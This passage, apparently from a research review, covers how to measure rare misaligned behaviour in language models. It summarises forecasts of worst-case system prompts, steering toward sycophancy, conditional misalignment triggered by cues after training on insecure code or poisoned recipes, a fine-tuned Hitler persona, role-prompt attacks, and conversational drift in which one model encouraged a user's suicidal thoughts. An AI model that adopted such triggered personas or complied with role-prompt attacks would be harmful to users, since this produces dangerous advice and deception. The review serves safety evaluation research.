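The Gumbel-tail method forecast how likely a misaligned answer would be under the worst system prompt, with an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. However, many of these forecasts were easy. If some test prompt already has a probability of 0.95, the worst prompt in deployment can exceed it by at most 0.05. On the harder cases, where no test prompt's probability exceeded 0.5, the errors were 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the log-normal fit. Since the Gumbel-tail method's overall average error was only 0.05,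 these harder cases can't have made up much more than a third of the total.

The Gumbel-tail method again tended to overestimate. It underestimated the worst prompt in 24 percent of cases, while the log-normal fit did so in about 90 percent of cases with tests of 100 or 200 prompts.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of how many system prompts would exceed 0.5 were off by a factor of about 11 with either 100 or 1,000 test prompts. Larger tests didn't help, probably in part because the researchers made these forecasts only when no test prompt had exceeded 0.5, so the behaviors that qualified for the larger tests were rarer. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the error to a factor of about 3.4, so chance variation between tests accounts for much of the error, but probably not all.

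Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions about a trait in three ways, one of which was to take the lowest of the ten probabilities of the misaligned answer. The lowest probability is high only if a system prompt makes the model favor the misaligned answer on all ten questions, so it is the closest of the three measures to a stable character. But the published errors are averaged over all three measures, so they do not show how well either forecasting method predicted the lowest probability.

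The grid also made it unlikely that a test would miss a whole kind of character. A random test of 100 prompts has about an 85 percent chance of including all 21 fields of work, and a test of 1,000 would include about 96 percent of the 315 pairings of field and tone. The experiments therefore did not show how well the forecasts work when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test. The results support the smooth case for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only for professional assistants that differ in subject and manner. They do not cover malicious characters, long conversations or open-ended action.

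### Steering toward sycophancy and hallucination

Angell and colleagues built their proposals from persona vectors, a technique that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. To build a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, a researcher has the model answer questions under two kinds of system prompt, one that encourages sycophancy and one that only asks the model to be helpful. A judge model then selects coherent responses, taking sycophantic ones from the first group and non-sycophantic ones from the second. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

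The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one sycophancy question, the user says that nine-to-five work is outdated and asks whether the model agrees. One hallucination question asks about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. A response counted as a hit if the judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed about 5 percent as many samples as naive sampling.

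A tester can't make a character as common as desired just by steering harder, because responses that stop making sense don't count under the coherence rule. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar limit in their yes-or-no tests, where very strong steering moved the models' answers toward an even split between yes and no.

Angell and colleagues chose leading questions so that brute-force sampling would produce the trait often enough to provide a reference. They note that an ordinary question has a negligible probability of getting a sycophantic or hallucinated response. They suggest a follow-up that would measure how often the traits appear in ordinary use by having a model of real users write the questions.

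The experiment also tested only traits that a system prompt can bring out. Building the vector requires responses that show the trait, so the method cannot build one for a character that no known prompt produces. The researchers compared the methods on a fixed set of 20 questions per trait, so the results do not support any of the three cases over the others, since those cases concern how a character's probability varies across queries.

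### Misbehavior that needs a cue

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove the problem or confine it to certain queries.

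One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, but it gave some when the same questions mentioned fish or the sea. The rate of misaligned answers was 8.7 percent when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent when the user asked the model to choose historical figures for a seafood dinner party.

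Other experiments used insecure code as the bad data. The cue was usually a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, but for the model trained on code with an educational purpose, it was wording about preparing a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
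| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fit the switched case, because a small change in the query raises the rate of misaligned answers many times over. The rate is also capped, since most answers remain acceptable even with the cue. For the last model in the table, the cap is so low that a user who included the cue would usually need well over 100 attempts to get one misaligned answer.

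These averages combine questions with very different rates of misaligned answers. One model was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats. Most of its misaligned answers to queries with the cue came from two of the eight questions. On a question that offered the model one wish, the rate did not always rise with the share of insecure code in the training data, so a developer cannot assume that a model with less bad training data is safer on every query. The same training data also affected the two models differently. After training on insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.3 percent of queries with the educational cue, compared with 7.1 percent for GPT-4.1.

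The results are weaker evidence about what happens without the cue. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, so a model with no misaligned answers in 800 could still have an average rate of almost 0.4 percent. Even a lower rate could account for most of the overall probability of a misaligned answer. Suppose one real query in 10,000 contains the cue, and 31.2 percent of those get a misaligned answer. Those answers would contribute about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall probability. If the model also gave misaligned answers to one in 1,000 queries without the cue, those would contribute about 30 times as much. Confirming that the cue accounts for most of the risk would take about 100,000 answers to queries without the cue, with none misaligned.

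The same limitation makes it unclear whether a tail forecast would work on these models. A count of zero could occur because all the elicitation probabilities are negligible, as in the switched case, or because they rise steadily from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ as queries become more like the training data. In the second case, a forecast might detect the trend. Calculating the probability of a fixed misaligned answer from the model's token probabilities would help to distinguish the two cases.

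### A character that appears without misbehaving

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues measured a character separately from the behavior associated with it. Their dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer. All 90 questions ask for an unusual answer format. In earlier work, GPT-4.1 had taken on the character only when a question asked for that format.

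Dubiński and colleagues combined this dataset with inoculation prompting. In this technique, developers add a system prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave the prompt out when they use the model. The hope is that the model will show the behavior only when asked for it. Here the added prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The researchers then tested the trained models on questions in the unusual format:

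| Model and system prompt | Gives its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers to eight other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without inoculation | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | Almost never | 6% |
| Inoculated, with the training prompt | Nearly 100% | 13% |

With the training prompt, the character is almost always present, but only 13 percent of answers are misaligned. This supports the capped case for GPT-4.1.

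The second row shows that multiplying the probability of a character by its rate of misbehavior can underestimate risk. If the character appears in 1 percent of responses and misbehaves 13 percent of the time, it would account for misaligned answers to 0.13 percent of questions. The measured rate is 6 percent, about 46 times higher, so this calculation leaves most of the misbehavior unexplained. The character may sometimes be present without giving its name, or it may be more common on the eight questions than on the question about its name.

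The cue's effect also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. When a system prompt told the models to be funny when role-playing, some called themselves Hitler 90 percent of the time and others never did. An estimate from one trained model can therefore be badly wrong for another trained on the same data.

### Predicting the character before the reply

Researchers could more easily estimate how often a character appears if they could detect it without waiting for a bad response. Chen and colleagues found that activations just before a reply can predict how strongly a prompt will bring out a trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on cues for emergent misalignment.

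Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on five kinds of harmful advice, with a system prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Without a system prompt, the trained 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time on average. Restoring the training prompt raised the rate to 48.1 percent. Less direct prompts, such as one about risky advice, also raised the rate.

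For each new system prompt, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. They measured how closely the direction of these activations matched that of the average activations from the training examples, then compared this similarity with the rate of misaligned answers. They used different questions for the two measurements, so the relationship between them could not come from the content of particular questions.

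The table shows rank correlations, which would be 1 if the measure ranked the system prompts in the same order as their rates of misbehavior. In a second test, the researchers trained models to write in capital letters under a particular system prompt, then looked for other prompts that also made them do so.

| Behavior | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|
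| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Activations predicted the behavior better than similarity in wording did in every row. A developer who searched past queries only for wording similar to a known cue could therefore miss some that bring out the same behavior. Dubiński and colleagues found that even system prompts asking for honesty or truth-seeking could bring back misalignment in inoculated GPT-4.1.

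The activation measure could also provide the graded score that splitting and other search methods need. A tester can calculate it for any query with a single pass through the model, even if no sampled response misbehaves. But the tester needs access to the model's activations and a known example of the context that produces the character.

The rank correlation of 0.89 is not enough to estimate the probability of misbehavior from similarity. It could arise if misbehavior rises steadily with similarity, or if misbehavior jumps at some threshold and varies only slightly on either side. The variation in strength between prompts is weak evidence for a steady rise in these two models, because each rate averages over several questions and five separately trained models. Such an average can look gradual even if each model switches abruptly on each question. The results also do not show how common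 strong cues are among real queries, because Kwon and colleagues chose their system prompts by hand.

Bigelow and colleagues provide better evidence for smooth change, because they varied the number of example answers in the prompt one step at a time. Their formula also worked for Llama-3.1-70B, where its predictions correlated at 0.98 with results left out of the fit. This larger model began to match a persona after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. The change can therefore be smooth but hard to observe, since few test queries would fall between those with too little evidence for the character and those with more than enough.

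### Drift over a conversation

A character can also appear gradually as a conversation goes on. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers averaged each model's activations when it answered normally, and again when it played roles from a list of 275, such as bard, ghost and consultant. They call the direction given by the difference between the two averages the Assistant Axis. A response's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

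They then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved much further from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. A test of only coding questions would therefore underestimate how often other characters appear in ordinary use, even with no attackers.

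The average position moved gradually, as expected in the smooth case. But an average over 100 conversations would also move gradually if each conversation switched suddenly at a different turn. In one published conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the model drifted away over several turns and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

To find out what causes the drift, Lu and colleagues tried to predict a response's position from the text of the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. They conclude that the current position depends more on the latest message than on the previous position.

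If this is right, bad replies may cluster mainly because a user keeps sending the kind of message that produces them. A test could then capture much of the risk in long conversations by sampling late messages from real conversations, as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does. However, the simulated users wrote each message in response to what the model had just said, so a message can reflect the model's earlier character. A cleaner experiment would switch to harmless messages after the drift and measure how quickly the usual character returns.

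Drift matters for safety only if the new character misbehaves. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a system prompt gave the model one of the 275 roles and the user asked a harmless question. In the second, the user made a harmful request. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with each of 440 harmful requests, for 1.21 million conversations per model. The correlation between the model's position after the first turn and the share of harmful responses in the second was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for only about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in that share.

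Much of the rest may depend on which character replaces the usual one. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful responses more often. Distance along the axis therefore roughly indicates whether another character is present, but a developer still has to measure how often each character misbehaves. Responses close to the usual character were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so a developer could concentrate tests on conversations that have moved away from that character.

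A single system prompt can change behavior much more than gradual drift does. When asked harmful questions with no assigned role, the three models gave harmful responses 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time. When a system prompt assigned a role chosen to make them comply, the rate rose to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent. This is closer to the switched case, but these prompts are attacks and do not represent ordinary traffic.

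Lu and colleagues also kept the activations of Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the Assistant end of the axis. This reduced harmful responses to the role prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on their tests of ability. The reduction is evidence that moving away from the usual character causes some of the harm. Just over 40 percent of the harmful responses remained, so a large part of the risk can persist even when the model stays close to its usual character by this measure.

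### When two models talk to each other

Conversations between models may drift further, because no person is there to bring them back to a task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran debates on 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, their responses started out similar to those of other models, then moved toward a style typical of that model. The pattern also appeared when no sides were assigned, and repeated runs of selected debates ended similarly.

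Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above 1 for every model, which they take as evidence that the end points are distinct. By their definition, the score can never be below 1, and two models with identical end points would score 2. Most published scores are between 1.5 and 2.4, so they add little to the evidence from the paths and repeated runs.

A model's behavior also depends on its conversation partner. In debates between different models, the others shifted toward Claude Haiku's style, including its tendency to comment on the conversation itself, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A developer who tests a model only with simulated users or copies of itself could therefore misestimate how often a behavior occurs when the model works with other models.

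These experiments measured the similarity of texts, not the probability of harmful behavior, so they do not distinguish between the three cases. But they show that the first few replies can be a poor guide to later ones. Ko and Geiping cite an example from Anthropic, in which more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to messages made up largely of symbols.
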